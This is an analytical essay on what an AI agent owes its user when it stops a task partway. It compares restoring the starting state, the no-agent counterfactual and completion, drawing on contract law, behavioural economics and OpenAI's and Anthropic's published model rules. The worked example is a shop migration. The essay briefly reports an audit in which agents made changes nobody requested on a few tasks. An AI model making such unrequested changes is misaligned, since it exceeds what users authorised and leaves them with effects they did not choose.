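# What an AI agent owes its user when it stops partway: choosing the baseline for "no worse off"

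## What "no worse off" can mean when an agent stops

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with real effects, such as moving files, sending messages or spending money. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, mostly uses the word "assistant" and keeps "agent" for more autonomous uses. The side effects it lists are examples of what an agent can leave behind, and include purchases, emails, deletions, wider permissions, and other AI systems working on parts of the job.

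An agent's principal is the person it acts for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the character and conduct the AI company Anthropic wants from its Claude models, uses the word for anyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These include Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. When a job goes unfinished, the principal who matters is ordinarily the user, who asked for it and has to live with the state it is left in.

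An agent abandons a task when it starts the task and stops before finishing, for any reason. It may hit an error it cannot get past, run out of money, come to doubt that the task is proper, or be told to stop. OpenAI also requires an agent to work within a scope of autonomy, an agreed set of limits on what it may do, spend and change without asking. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, and when the timer runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. An agent that follows its rules will therefore sometimes stop partway, so "abandon" here does not imply fault.

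Askell and Carlsmith compare the agent to a surgeon with doubts, who should decline an operation rather than stop partway through, because an incomplete action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. This matters less when the agent is near a safe stopping point, a stage of the task where stopping leaves nothing half-done that harms the user. An agent copying a photo library can stop at almost any point if it leaves the originals alone, but an agent that stops after ending a tenant's old lease and before signing the new one leaves the tenant without a lease.

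### Worse than what?

A natural minimum to ask of an agent that gives up is that it leave the user no worse off. We can't tell what this permits or forbids until we choose a baseline, the position with which we compare the user's actual one. The surgeon example already involves two baselines, since a half-finished operation can be worse than a finished one and also worse than no operation. A user can also be better off than when the agent began but worse off than if she had hired someone else.

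There are three usual baselines for "no worse off". The starting state is how things stood when the task began, which lawyers call the status quo ante. The no-agent counterfactual is how things would stand now if the agent had never been given the task. The third baseline is the position the user would be in if the agent had finished. People tend to treat the first two as the same because they coincide whenever nothing else would have changed in the meantime, but usually something would have.

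American rescue law has used "no worse off" with a stated baseline. LawShelf's *Aid In Emergency*, a guide to this part of tort law, reports that some states forbid a rescuer to abandon the effort, while others let him quit without liability if he leaves the person in no worse a condition than when he found him. In its example, a man called Bono finds Edge lying on the sidewalk, moves him, and then gives up. Bono is liable even under the lenient rule, and even if Edge is no sicker, because people could see Edge on the sidewalk and now perhaps they can't. The baseline therefore includes the victim's chances of getting help from someone else as well as his physical condition.

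*Miller v. Arnal Corp.* (Arizona, 1981), the case that LawShelf cites, shows why the choice of baseline matters. Miller lost all ten toes and the fingers of his right hand to exposure, and he argued that the defendant put him in a worse position by calling off a rescue. He wanted the jury to hear a rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, that someone who undertakes to protect another and does it carelessly is liable for physical harm that results from the other's reliance on the undertaking. A man stranded in the cold gets worse by the hour, so he is almost certainly worse off when a rescue is called off than when it set out, and by that baseline nearly every failed rescue would harm him. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had nobody set out, the answer depends on what he did, or gave up doing, because he thought help was coming.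 Philosophers who define harm as leaving someone worse off disagree about much the same choice.

### The three interests in contract law

Contract law has the most developed vocabulary for this choice, and most of it goes back to Fuller and Perdue's *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936). Fuller and Perdue objected to the way courts talked about damages, as if a judge only measured an existing injury. They pointed out that when a court awards the profit a person would have made on a broken contract, it "compensates" him with something he never had. The missing profit is a loss "only by reference to an unstated ought". "No worse off" has the same problem, because whoever applies it has already decided what the user ought to have had.

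They then separated three purposes that an award of damages can serve.

- The restitution interest. One party, relying on a promise, has given something of value to the party who made it, who then fails to perform. The court makes the promisor hand that value back. The aim is to stop him from gaining at the other's expense.
- The reliance interest. The party who received the promise has changed his position because of it. A buyer of land has paid for a check of the seller's title, say, or has let the chance of other contracts go by. The court undoes the harm that relying on the promise did, and aims to leave him as well placed as he was before anyone promised him anything.
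- The expectation interest. Nobody need have relied on anything or gained anything. The court gives the disappointed party what the promise led him to expect, either by ordering performance or by awarding its value in money, so that he ends up where performance would have put him.

Courts normally award the expectation measure. Fuller and Perdue thought this practice needed defending, and they did not regard the three claims as equally strong.

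The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practitioners, later wrote the same three interests into its Restatement (Second) of Contracts. The text, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Remedies*, gives an example. A builder agrees to put up a building for $100,000, and the work would cost him $90,000. The customer, who has paid nothing, backs out either before anyone has done anything or after the builder has spent $60,000, none of which he can salvage. In the second case, the half-built structure is worth $40,000 to the customer.

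| The builder's interest | If the customer backs out at once | If the customer backs out after $60,000 of work |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | $0 | $40,000 |
| Reliance | $0 | $60,000 |
| Expectation | $10,000 | $70,000 |

The $70,000 is the price minus the $30,000 the builder no longer has to spend. In the right-hand column, the builder's actual situation is the same in every row. He has spent the same money and has the same shortfall, but the sum that would leave him "no worse off" ranges from $40,000 to $70,000 depending on the comparison.

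The interests overlap. *Promisee's Interests Protected by Contract*, a textbook chapter, notes that the same person may have two or all three of them. Fuller and Perdue go further and treat restitution as a special case of reliance wherever one side's gain is the other side's loss. For example, if a customer pays a provider who then fails to deliver, the fee falls under restitution because the provider should return it, and under reliance because the customer paid it believing the promise. Adding the two interests together would therefore count the fee twice.

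The wording of the reliance interest has also shifted. Fuller and Perdue refer to the position the person "was in" before the promise, while the Restatement refers to the position he "would have been in had the contract not been made". The newer wording therefore compares his position with where he would be now without the contract, rather than where he was on an earlier date. The difference may be slight for a half-built house. It is larger for someone whose business keeps running while an agent works on it, because she can't return to last week's position and may not want to. A smaller complication is that the moment before the promise can come earlier than the starting state, since a user may well spend money or turn down other offers between hiring an agent and setting it to work.

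### Why an agent's options do not line up with them

An agent that is about to stop can try to restore what it changed, protect the user from losses she incurred by relying on it, or get her as close as possible to the finished result. Of the three legal interests in Fuller and Perdue, the reliance interest is the one that aims to put someone back where they stood before the promise. Restoring is therefore different from restitution, which concerns what the promisor received. A provider that refunds its fee but leaves the user's files scattered across two servers has made restitution without restoring anything.

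Undoing the agent's own changes is narrower than either, because it covers only what the agent did. Engineers do this either with a rollback, which returns a system to a saved earlier state, or with a compensating action, a new action that cancels the effect of an earlier one, as a refund cancels a charge. Suppose an agent has renamed half the files in a company's archive when it stops. A rollback restores the old names. It does not return the fee, which the provider holds and the agent probably cannot touch. It also does not make up for the software the company bought to suit the new names, or for the archivist the company told not to come. Hiring the archivist was a forgone alternative, another way of getting the job done that the user passed up because the agent had taken it on. Fuller and Perdue's definition of reliance can include such losses, though they left open whether courts should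 award compensation for them.

The match is closer for completion, but still loose. A court can order the whole performance or award its whole value, but an agent that is stopping can presumably do neither. It can finish the stage that matters most, or leave the work in a condition that someone else can take over. In a similar illustration from the Restatement, a contractor agrees to build a monument in a customer's yard for $10,000 and abandons the job once the foundation is in. Another contractor would finish it for $6,000, and the Restatement uses that cost to value the customer's expectation interest. Such a cost depends partly on whether the next contractor can build on the foundation.

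Legal damages and an agent's obligations also differ in timing, which probably matters more than the differences in definition. By the time a court hears a case about a breach, the loss has usually already happened, and the court can only decide who pays. An agent that is about to stop can often still reopen what it closed, finish a step, or warn the user while she has time to call someone else. OpenAI wants its models to prepare for this before they take an irreversible step, in case the plan fails or someone shuts the system down abruptly. It suggests backups, trial runs, and a clear record of what the agent did and how to reverse it. It also prefers actions that the agent can easily reverse itself to actions that the user would have to reverse.

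A crash ends this freedom, and the shutdown timer may too. OpenAI also forbids actions outside the agreed scope, even ones that seem to be in the user's best interest, so an agent that knows how to tidy up may still need permission.

The legal setting also differs because Fuller and Perdue assume a promise and a failure to keep it. If anyone made a promise here, it was probably the company that provides the agent, and many stops break no promise. The legal measures can still be useful. The Restatement allows restitution in some cases where performance became impracticable and nobody was at fault, and it describes the three interests as "not inflexible limits on relief". An agent or its designer can take from these measures ways to assess a user's loss and reasons for caring about one loss more than another. But the measures were built for a judge who decides on a payment afterwards, so a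 rule for what to do at the moment of stopping has to come from somewhere else.

### The online shop

An invented case lets us compare the baselines on one set of facts. A shop owner pays $60 for an agent to move her online shop to a new platform. Counting on the move, she pays a non-refundable $150 for her first month on the new platform. She also turns down a contractor who asked $400 for the same job and would now charge $700. The finished move is worth $1,200 to her before costs.

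The agent starts on Friday at 18:00, while the old shop keeps taking orders. By Saturday at 22:00, 14 new orders have come in, and the agent closes the old shop to orders. The agent stops at 23:00, with 60% of the catalogue on the new platform. If the shop reopens by Sunday at 08:00, the owner loses no sales. Each day it stays closed after that costs her $80.

The $1,200 is her own valuation, and another shopkeeper might put it at half that. The Restatement likewise starts from what a contract is worth to the person who made it, even if their reasons are unusual, but courts often use market prices because the other party could not have foreseen a private value or because nobody can prove it. An agent is in a similar position to that other party. It would not find the $1,200 or the contractor in a catalogue or an order list, so it would know of them only if the owner had mentioned them or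 it had asked.

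## What users reasonably assume, and how to settle it before work starts

The agent doesn't know that the shop owner turned down a contractor. She doesn't know how often such moves fail, though the company that provides the agent probably does. Both sides start the weekend with their own idea of what happens if the work stops, and neither may think to mention it. Her assumptions affect what she does beforehand, such as sending the contractor away, and what she compares the result with afterwards.

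### What people compare a failure with

Much of the economics on this goes back to Kőszegi and Rabin's *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006). People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, but what counts as a loss depends on the reference point. Economists had usually taken the reference point to be what a person already has, but Kőszegi and Rabin took it to be what the person recently expected to have. On their account, an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if she earned much less before.

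Their formula adds a feeling of gain or loss to the ordinary value of an outcome:

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here c is what the person gets, r is what she expected, and m gives the ordinary value of each. The function μ converts the difference between those values into a felt gain or loss. In the simplest version, it multiplies a gain by η and a loss by ηλ, where λ is greater than 1. A person unsure what will happen compares the outcome with every possibility she had in mind, weighting each by how likely she thought it was.

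Suppose the agent fails but leaves the old shop exactly as it was, and set aside what the owner has already paid. Take η as 1 and λ as 2 for illustration. If she was certain of getting a move worth $1,200 to her, she feels a loss of $2,400. If she thought the chance of success was 75%, she feels a loss of $1,800. If she never hired the agent, she feels no loss. Her shop is in the same condition in all three cases, so anyone using the starting state as the baseline would treat them alike.

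Timing matters too, because the theory concerns expectations the person held for some time before the outcome. If the agent first mentions the risk at 22:55 on Saturday, five minutes before it stops, the warning probably comes too late to change what she compares the result with, and certainly too late to change what she told the contractor.

The experimental support is mixed. Abeler, Falk, Götte and Huffman (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, paid people to count zeros in tables for as long as they liked. At the end, an even-odds draw gave each person either their accumulated earnings or a fixed sum they had known about from the start, which was €3 for some and €7 for others. The fixed sum didn't affect what another table would earn, yet people in the €7 group worked until they had about €9.20 on average, compared with about €7.40 in the €3 group. Heffetz and List (2014),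 in *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?*, varied how likely people were to keep an object and found little sign that this affected their willingness to swap it. Expectations are probably one reference point among several, including what people already had.

People's expectations of a deal depend partly on its wording. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder tested this in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011), where buyers and sellers traded under one of two kinds of contract. One fixed the price in advance. The other set only a range, and the buyer picked a price within it after the seller's costs became known. The seller then chose normal or low quality. Low quality cut the product's value to the buyer from 140 to 100 and cost the seller 5 extra, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

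Sellers chose low quality about 6% of the time under fixed prices. Under a price range, they did so about 25% of the time when costs were low, even though buyers paid them more on average (roughly 51, compared with 41 under fixed prices). Fehr, Hart and Zehnder argue that a range lets each side hope for a price near the end that favors it, and a seller who gets less feels cheated. But fixed prices made trade impossible when the seller's costs turned out to be high.

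This experiment is about prices, not abandoned jobs, but a promise to "take care of the move and sort out any problems" resembles a price range because the two sides can read it differently. The owner can read it as a promise to get the shop moved whatever happens, and the provider can read it as a promise to try. Stating definitely what the agent will do if it stops leaves less room for these different readings, but also makes it harder to adapt to unforeseen problems.

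People also care why the other side failed. In *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract*, Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron (2009) used online questionnaires to ask people how much someone who breaks a contract should pay and how wrong the breach was. Respondents were harsher on someone who broke a contract to take a better offer than on someone who did it to avoid a loss. The ordinary legal measure of damages ignores the motive, because the other party loses the same amount either way. A shop owner may likewise accept a crash more readily than a provider's decision to shift computing power to a better-paying customer, even if both leave her with 60% of a catalogue.

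A later experiment suggests that written exit terms also affect the party who might break the contract. Wilkinson-Ryan (2010), in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, found people more willing to break a contract for a better deal when the contract stated what a breach would cost. They seem to treat the stated sum as the price of leaving. A provider that writes "we refund the fee if the agent stops" may therefore face fewer complaints but also become less concerned about the agent stopping. Customers would then need both the refund and some assurance about the condition of their shops.

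All these experiments concern dealings between people, so applying them to an AI agent is an inference. It seems safest when the user thinks she is dealing with a company, and weaker when she thinks of the agent as software that sometimes breaks. At most, we can conclude that a user who believed the job would get done will probably compare the result with a finished job, and that what the provider says early enough can shift that comparison.

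### What a user may reasonably assume

A user can sincerely expect something without having a fair claim to it. The owner may have expected a flawless move because a friend had one. It seems fairer to hold a provider to expectations it created, or could see and did nothing to correct.

The price is some evidence of what the provider agreed to cover. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts allows a court to limit damages when the loss is far out of proportion to the price, because a small price suggests that nobody meant the deal to cover so large a risk. In the shop example, if the provider agreed to pay a replacement contractor $700 each time the agent failed, a failure rate of 8.6% would use up the entire $60 fee, before any other costs. The owner can't reasonably assume that the fee includes such a guarantee. It is more reasonable for her to expect the agent to reopen a shop that it closed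 itself, if this takes it a minute.

Advertising can lead her to reasonably assume more than the price alone would suggest. A provider that advertises "Moves your shop while you sleep" is telling her that she needn't watch, so she may fairly assume that she will either wake to a working shop or hear that something has gone wrong. "Helps you move your shop" implies much less. If the provider uses the first slogan and charges $60, it has itself created the doubt about what the fee covers.

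Warnings have the opposite effect, but only if they reach the user and tell her something specific. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visits to online software shops and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part. A clause on the ninth screen may protect the provider in court, but it won't have changed what the owner expected. A general line that AI can make mistakes is little better, because she would probably think of a misspelled product name, not a shop that is closed on Sunday morning.

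The agent's own statements may count for most, because they come last and concern the user's particular job. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a customer he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page of the airline's website gave the correct policy, which did not allow this. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and found that the customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him C$650.88, the difference between what he had paid and the fare the chatbot had led him to expect.

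The case is about a false statement of policy and comes from a small-claims body, so its authority is limited. But the same reasoning would apply to an agent that tells the owner on Friday evening, "Your new shop will be live by Sunday." If the provider's terms warn that the move may fail, the agent has contradicted them. OpenAI has recently given this issue more attention, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec in August (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

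Users should also be careful about inferring too much from developers' published rules. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect its latest rules. Askell and Carlsmith likewise warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, which they say covers only Anthropic's general-access models. Published rules are better evidence of what an agent is likely to try to do than of whether it will succeed, and they usually don't tell the owner what the company that sold her the service has agreed to.

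### What developers publish about stopping

The surgeon comparison in Askell and Carlsmith (January 2026) is the passage most directly about abandoned tasks. They warn against stopping halfway but do not choose between the comparison's two baselines, the completed task and the task never begun.

The surgeon comparison is enough for advice about when to raise doubts, because before the first incision the surgeon can still reach either position and only needs to know that the middle is dangerous. At 23:00 on Saturday, the agent is already in the middle. The comparison gives it a reason to leave the half-done state but no reason to prefer one way out. It could reopen the old shop, which would bring the owner closer to where she would be if it had never started, or use whatever time it has left to move more of the catalogue, which would bring her closer to a finished move.

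The omission fits the constitution's general preference for good judgment over fixed rules, which it says often fail to anticipate a situation. The constitution also says that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, and that they make most sense where mistakes are serious enough for predictability to become critical. An agent's exit often meets that condition, at least for the user. She has to decide on Thursday whether to keep the contractor waiting, and she can't base that decision on a judgment the agent will make on Saturday night. The constitution leaves room for Anthropic to issue more specific guidance, and the surgeon comparison doesn't prevent a company that builds on Claude from writing its own exit rule.

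OpenAI has relied more on an agreement made in advance. When it added its rules for agents in September 2025, it compared the model in its release notes to a consultant working under a written scope of work, with the user's "explicit or implicit agreement" on permitted actions, subgoals and costs. A user can implicitly agree to a scope without having thought about what happens if the work stops.

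OpenAI (2025) wanted the scope to specify which subgoals the agent could pursue, which side effects were acceptable, how to trade them off, and when the agent had to pause and ask. The scope could come from a product's design, as when a programmer switches on a setting that applies code changes automatically, or from a conversation about one job. Either way, it was supposed to resolve the most important uncertainties without requiring so many confirmations that the user learned to approve everything. If the agent couldn't finish within the scope, it had to tell the user and ask for a wider one. Any agents it brought in had to work within the same scope and obey an order to stop.

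OpenAI also suggested keeping the scope as a structured record that software could check and enforce. The shop owner's record might look like this, with OpenAI's suggested fields on the left and invented entries on the right.

| Field | Entry for the shop |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | The administration pages of both platforms; messages to the owner |
| latest_time | Sunday, 08:00 |
| max_cost | The $60 fee and no other spending |
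| tool_constraints | Delete nothing on the old platform; ask before closing the old shop |
| additional_details | Stop moving the catalogue by 06:00. If the move is unfinished, reopen the old shop, keep every new order and tell the owner |

The last row matters most for an exit. The suggested record has a single time limit for the whole job, and an agent that spends all of it moving products has no authority left to reopen anything. Setting aside the last two hours avoids this. The free-text field also gives advance permission for an action the agent might otherwise have to request from someone who is asleep.

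OpenAI's own example of a negotiated scope shows how easily people forget to agree on what happens if the agent stops partway. A user asks for a business trip to London, and the model confirms the dates, the hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline for booking. They don't discuss what the model should do if it books the flights and then can't find a hotel. The user might want it to cancel the flights, hold them for a day, or choose a hotel farther away. One more question during this exchange, before any money is spent, would settle the matter.

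In a closer example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe her from newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI's preferred reply offers to show her the list first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them so that she can recover them. If the agent then stopped halfway, some emails would be in an unfamiliar folder but none would be lost, so archiving makes the question of what the agent owes her when it stops much less important.

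The 2025 rules on side effects also mix baselines. OpenAI recommended backups and reversal steps, which help restore the earlier state. But it also told the model to minimise "bad surprises", which it described as unexpected, lasting bad outcomes from actions the user may not have meant to allow. Whether an outcome is unexpected depends on what the user thought would happen. An owner who knows that the old shop will close for an hour isn't surprised when it does, but one who thought it would stay open throughout may be. Neither rule applies much to the contractor she turned away, because the agent took no action there.

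OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement, which lists revised guidance on side effects among the changes. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026) reports that, according to the changelog, the revision gives clearer directions on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. The revision also moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, where no user or developer could override it, to the user level.

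The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted the move but passed on an assessment by Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. This seems about right for someone who deals directly with OpenAI, since she could always approve a risky step. The change may matter more for our shop owner, who buys her agent from another company. Under the 2025 rules, developers as well as users could explicitly override a user-level rule, and users often couldn't see the developer's instructions. thezvi describes the order of authority as fundamentally unchanged. If developers can still override the rule this way, the provider could tell the agent to put speed ahead of backups without the owner knowing. An owner who wants backups should therefore get the provider to agree to them and not rely on OpenAI's general rule.

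In an example from the new version, Infobae reports, a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states these assumptions and lets her correct them. An agent moving a shop to a new platform could likewise tell the owner before it starts that it assumes she wants to be open by Sunday morning, even if this means staying on the old platform, and ask her to correct it if she would rather stay closed until the move is finished.

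### Which rule applies when nobody said anything

No scope covers everything, so someone has to decide what applies to the cases it leaves out. In 2025, OpenAI told its model to generally assume that users want what an average, reasonable person wants. When the model was acting in the world and the user's goals were unclear, it was also supposed to limit the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise describes a model that fills in missing details itself while controlling its effects on the world.

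Lawyers call a rule that fills a gap in an agreement a default rule. The parties can replace it by agreeing on something else. The usual advice is to choose the term most parties would have chosen, so that few of them have to spend time replacing it. Ayres and Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that when one side knows more than the other, a rule that the better-informed side dislikes may be better, because that side then has to raise the subject to change it. They called such a rule a penalty default.

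On their reading, American sales law contains both kinds. If a contract for goods leaves out the price, a court can fill in a reasonable one. If it leaves out the quantity, the court won't enforce it, which in effect sets the quantity at zero. Almost no one making a contract wants that, but the rule is useful because it makes the parties state the quantity, which they can do far more easily than a court can guess it.

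Ayres and Gertner's reading of *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854, is closer to the shop owner's position. A carrier was late delivering a broken mill shaft for replacement, and the mill stood idle in the meantime. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because, in its view, the carrier hadn't known the mill would stop without the shaft. Ayres and Gertner thought the ruling gave millers a reason to speak up. A carrier who knows what is at stake can take more care or charge more.

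Ayres and Gertner also gave an example where the professional has the information. A house buyer pays a deposit and then backs out, and the contract between the seller and her estate agent doesn't say which of them keeps the money. Even if most sellers and agents would agree to split it, Ayres and Gertner would give it to the seller, because the agent handles many sales and knows that the problem comes up, whereas a person selling her only house may never have thought of it. If the agent wants a share, he can ask for one in the contract, and she will then learn about the issue.

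Most customers of the shop-moving service would probably want the agent to reopen the old shop if it stops partway, since reopening costs the provider almost nothing and a closed shop costs this owner $80 a day. They probably wouldn't all want to pay for guaranteed completion. If the agent fails on one job in ten, a promise to pay $700 for a replacement contractor costs the provider an average of $70 per job, which would more than double the price. A default based on what most customers want would therefore include reopening the old shop but not paying to finish the move. This is a guess about demand, which a provider could test by offering both versions and seeing which one people buy.

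A penalty default takes more thought, because each side knows something the other doesn't. The provider knows how often the agent stops, which steps it can reverse, and whether anyone is on call at night. If the provider has said nothing about stopping, we might hold it to something it would rather avoid, such as paying for lost sales while the shop is closed. It can escape this by telling the owner clearly what it will and won't do. The owner knows that she has another offer and that the move is worth $1,200 to her. If someone has asked her about other plans and she has said nothing, she bears the loss of an alternative that nobody else could have known about.

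The provider should have the duty to speak first. Hadley ran a mill and sent freight as a matter of business, but a shop owner may have no idea that an agent needs to know about a contractor. It would be harsh to penalise her for not mentioning one before the provider has asked. The provider runs the service many times a week and can put one question on the order page.

Penalty defaults have weaknesses too. Ayres and Gertner recognised that people sometimes withhold information because doing so benefits them. The owner may suspect that if she mentions the $1,200, the provider will charge her more. She can avoid this by telling the agent only what it needs, which is that she has another offer that lapses on Friday. Eric Posner argued in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006) that the standard legal examples have other explanations. His argument is about what courts do,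 so a company or regulator could adopt such a rule for agents even if he's right.

Disclosure that nobody reads is a more serious problem. If a provider can escape an unfavourable default with a sentence in its licence agreement, perhaps two customers in a thousand will open the agreement, on the figures from Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen. The provider then avoids the default without informing the owner, which defeats the default's purpose. Ayres and Gertner pointed out that lawmakers also have to choose what the parties must do to replace a default. For agents, a sensible requirement would be a short notice on the order page, shown before payment, which the agent's later statements must not contradict.

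### A notice for the shop owner

The notice has to reach her before she pays the $150 and before she answers the contractor. If it appears at 18:00 on Friday, when the agent starts, it can still affect how she watches over the move but not whether she gave up her other option. The provider might write:

> The agent may stop before your shop has fully moved. Your old shop will keep taking orders until the final switch, and the agent will ask you before closing it. If the agent stops after that, it will reopen your old shop by 08:00 on Sunday, keep all your orders, and message you a list of what has moved. If the agent itself breaks down, our night staff will do this. If the move doesn't finish, we will refund your $60, but we won't pay for your new platform's subscription, another contractor, or finishing the move. We therefore suggest waiting to subscribe, if you can, and keeping any other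 offer open until Sunday. If you tell us now about an offer that will expire or a date by which you must have moved, we'll tell you whether we can work to it before you pay.

The terms are invented, and a provider could reasonably choose others. A more expensive service might offer to pay the contractor. But a provider without night staff shouldn't promise these terms, since a crashed agent can't reopen the shop. That provider would have to tell the owner that she may need to reopen it herself, and give her the steps in advance.

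The notice specifies what the provider will put right and what remains her own risk. It avoids the phrase "no worse off", which would leave her to guess the baseline. The refund returns what she paid the provider, and reopening the shop reverses the agent's most costly change. The advice to wait before subscribing protects her from losses the provider won't cover, and following it is little trouble if the new platform lets her subscribe on the day of the switch. But she can't wait if the agent needs an active subscription to copy the catalogue. She then has to pay the $150 first, and the provider should tell her so, because it knows this and she may not.

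The final question is the one most likely to change what happens. Suppose she replies that a contractor will do the job for $400 if she confirms by Friday, and would want $700 after that. The provider can then tell her how often similar moves fail, so she can weigh that risk when she compares the two offers. The contractor costs $400 if she confirms in time. The agent costs $60 if it succeeds, but if it fails and the provider refunds the fee, she pays $700 for the contractor. Counting only these sums, the agent is cheaper on average if it succeeds more than about 47% of the time. She might still prefer the contractor if she can't face a second weekend of this. Either way, she chooses knowing what she would be left with, and if she hires the agent, the agent has been told about the offer she is giving up.

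## Recording what changed and choosing the point of comparison

At 23:00 on Saturday, partway through the move, the shop is closed, there are 14 new orders, and part of the catalogue is on another platform. Whether each of these counts against the agent depends on who caused it and when. Someone has to establish those facts before choosing a baseline, and some of them will be hard to recover by Monday.

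### What to write down at the stop

A usable record covers what the agent changed, what the user changed, what other people and systems did in the meantime, what is still running, and what gets worse if nobody acts.

| To record | The shop at 23:00 on Saturday | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's changes | 60% of the catalogue copied to the new platform; old shop closed to orders at 22:00 | The agent's log, checked against both platforms |
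| The owner's changes | $150 paid for the new platform; contractor turned down; any prices or stock levels she edited since Friday | The owner; the old platform's edit history |
| What others did | Customers placed 14 orders before the shop closed; any fault at either platform | Order list; the platforms' status pages |
| Still running | Any copying job queued on the new platform; the subscription, if it renews | Both platforms' account pages |
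| Gets worse with time | Lost sales of $80 a day after 08:00 on Sunday; 14 customers waiting for their goods | The owner's usual sales; promised delivery dates |

The agent's log isn't enough for the first row. *Work Agents* (2026) points out that an action can take effect before the agent has stored the confirmation, so an agent that resumes after an interruption should inspect the actual effect before it retries or repairs anything. If our agent crashed just after asking the old platform to close the shop, its log would show the request but no result. Someone would have to try placing an order to find out whether the shop had closed.

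Agents also make changes that nobody asked for. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports an audit of such changes on tasks that only required the agent to look something up. An agent that typed commands made unrequested changes on 9 of 465 tasks, and one that used a fixed set of tools did so on 2 of 466. These rates are low, but the tasks were short and used one platform each. According to the paper, side effects are likely to matter more in harder work. The audit couldn't cover an agent that clicked through web pages, because in that agent's log a click that submits a form looks the same as a click that opens a menu. An agent that uses the administration pages to move a shop would probably leave the same kind of log.

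A saved copy of both shops from Friday evening avoids this problem, since anyone can compare it with the shops as they are when the agent stops. The comparison has to be broad because, as *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) observes, nobody can list beforehand every extra item an agent might put in a cart or every service it might sign up for. But a broad comparison also picks up the 14 orders, and it doesn't show who made each change, so we need the log again. A difference that matches nothing the agent requested probably came from the owner, a customer or the platform.

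Testers have often not needed to separate these. *EnvOS* (2026) notes that evaluations commonly treat an application as fixed once a test begins. A good score on such a test is weak evidence that an agent will notice an order that arrives at 21:50.

The owner's row has to include what she did before Friday at 18:00, because she turned the contractor down before the agent started. It should also record why she took each action. She paid the $150 because of the move, but she would have corrected a wrong price anyway, so we exclude only the payment when we work out how things would stand without the agent.

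The record also helps whoever takes over. *Do Not Restart* (2026) studies handoffs in which one AI model continues another's half-done task, and finds that neither the original request nor the current state necessarily shows what remains to be done. The successor also needs to know which choices the user has accepted and which obligations are still open, such as 14 parcels to send. A sample record in *Handoff Debt* (2026) separates checked facts from the previous agent's notes. An entry like "60% copied" belongs in the notes until someone confirms it by counting the products on the new platform.

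### Friday's shop, or the shop without the agent

We can use the record to compare the owner's position with the starting state or with the no-agent counterfactual. On Friday at 18:00, she had an open shop and none of the 14 orders. Without the agent, she would now have an open shop and all 14, assuming those customers would have ordered anyway.

Restoring the starting state literally would mean loading Friday's saved copy and wiping out the orders, which few people would defend. Using the starting state only to add up her gains and losses is also misleading. Suppose the orders bring her $210 in profit and the shop then stays closed for two days, which costs her $160 in lost sales. She is $50 better off than on Friday, so by that baseline the agent has left her no worse off. But this counts the $210 in the agent's favor, although the agent did nothing to attract those customers. Compared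 with the no-agent counterfactual, she is $160 worse off.

A fault at the old platform has the opposite effect. Suppose the platform loses all her product photos at 21:00 on Saturday through its own error. She had the photos on Friday, so by the Friday baseline the agent would have to replace them before it could leave. She would have lost them without the agent anyway, so by the no-agent baseline it owes her nothing for them. If it has already copied the photos to the new platform, it should surely tell her, but only as ordinary helpfulness. The record should include the cause of the fault as well as its time, because if the agent's heavy copying caused it, both baselines would require the agent to replace the photos.

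The starting state has one advantage, which is that somebody can save it. The no-agent counterfactual never existed, so nobody can list the orders that customers would have placed on a Sunday when the shop was closed. A workable compromise is to start with Friday's saved copy and add the events that would have happened anyway, such as the 14 orders, the owner's price corrections and the lost photos. Estimates are then needed only where the agent's presence may have changed what other people did.

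### Two accounts of harm

Philosophers disagree in much the same way about what it is to harm someone. On the temporal account, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she was before. On the counterfactual account, it harms her if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. In the more exact version Hanna (2015) gives in *Harm*, the person must be better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than she is as a result of it. The closest world is, roughly, the one that otherwise differs least from ours.

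The main objection to the temporal account is that people's situations are already changing when something happens to them. Deleting the 14 orders would put the owner back where she was on Friday, so it isn't a harm on the temporal account. Nearly any failed rescue would be a harm, including the one in *Miller v. Arnal Corp.* *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) says that philosophers seldom take the temporal account seriously because the counterexamples seem to refute it. Unruh defends the account against them and considers it more plausible than the counterfactual account, so the question is still open.

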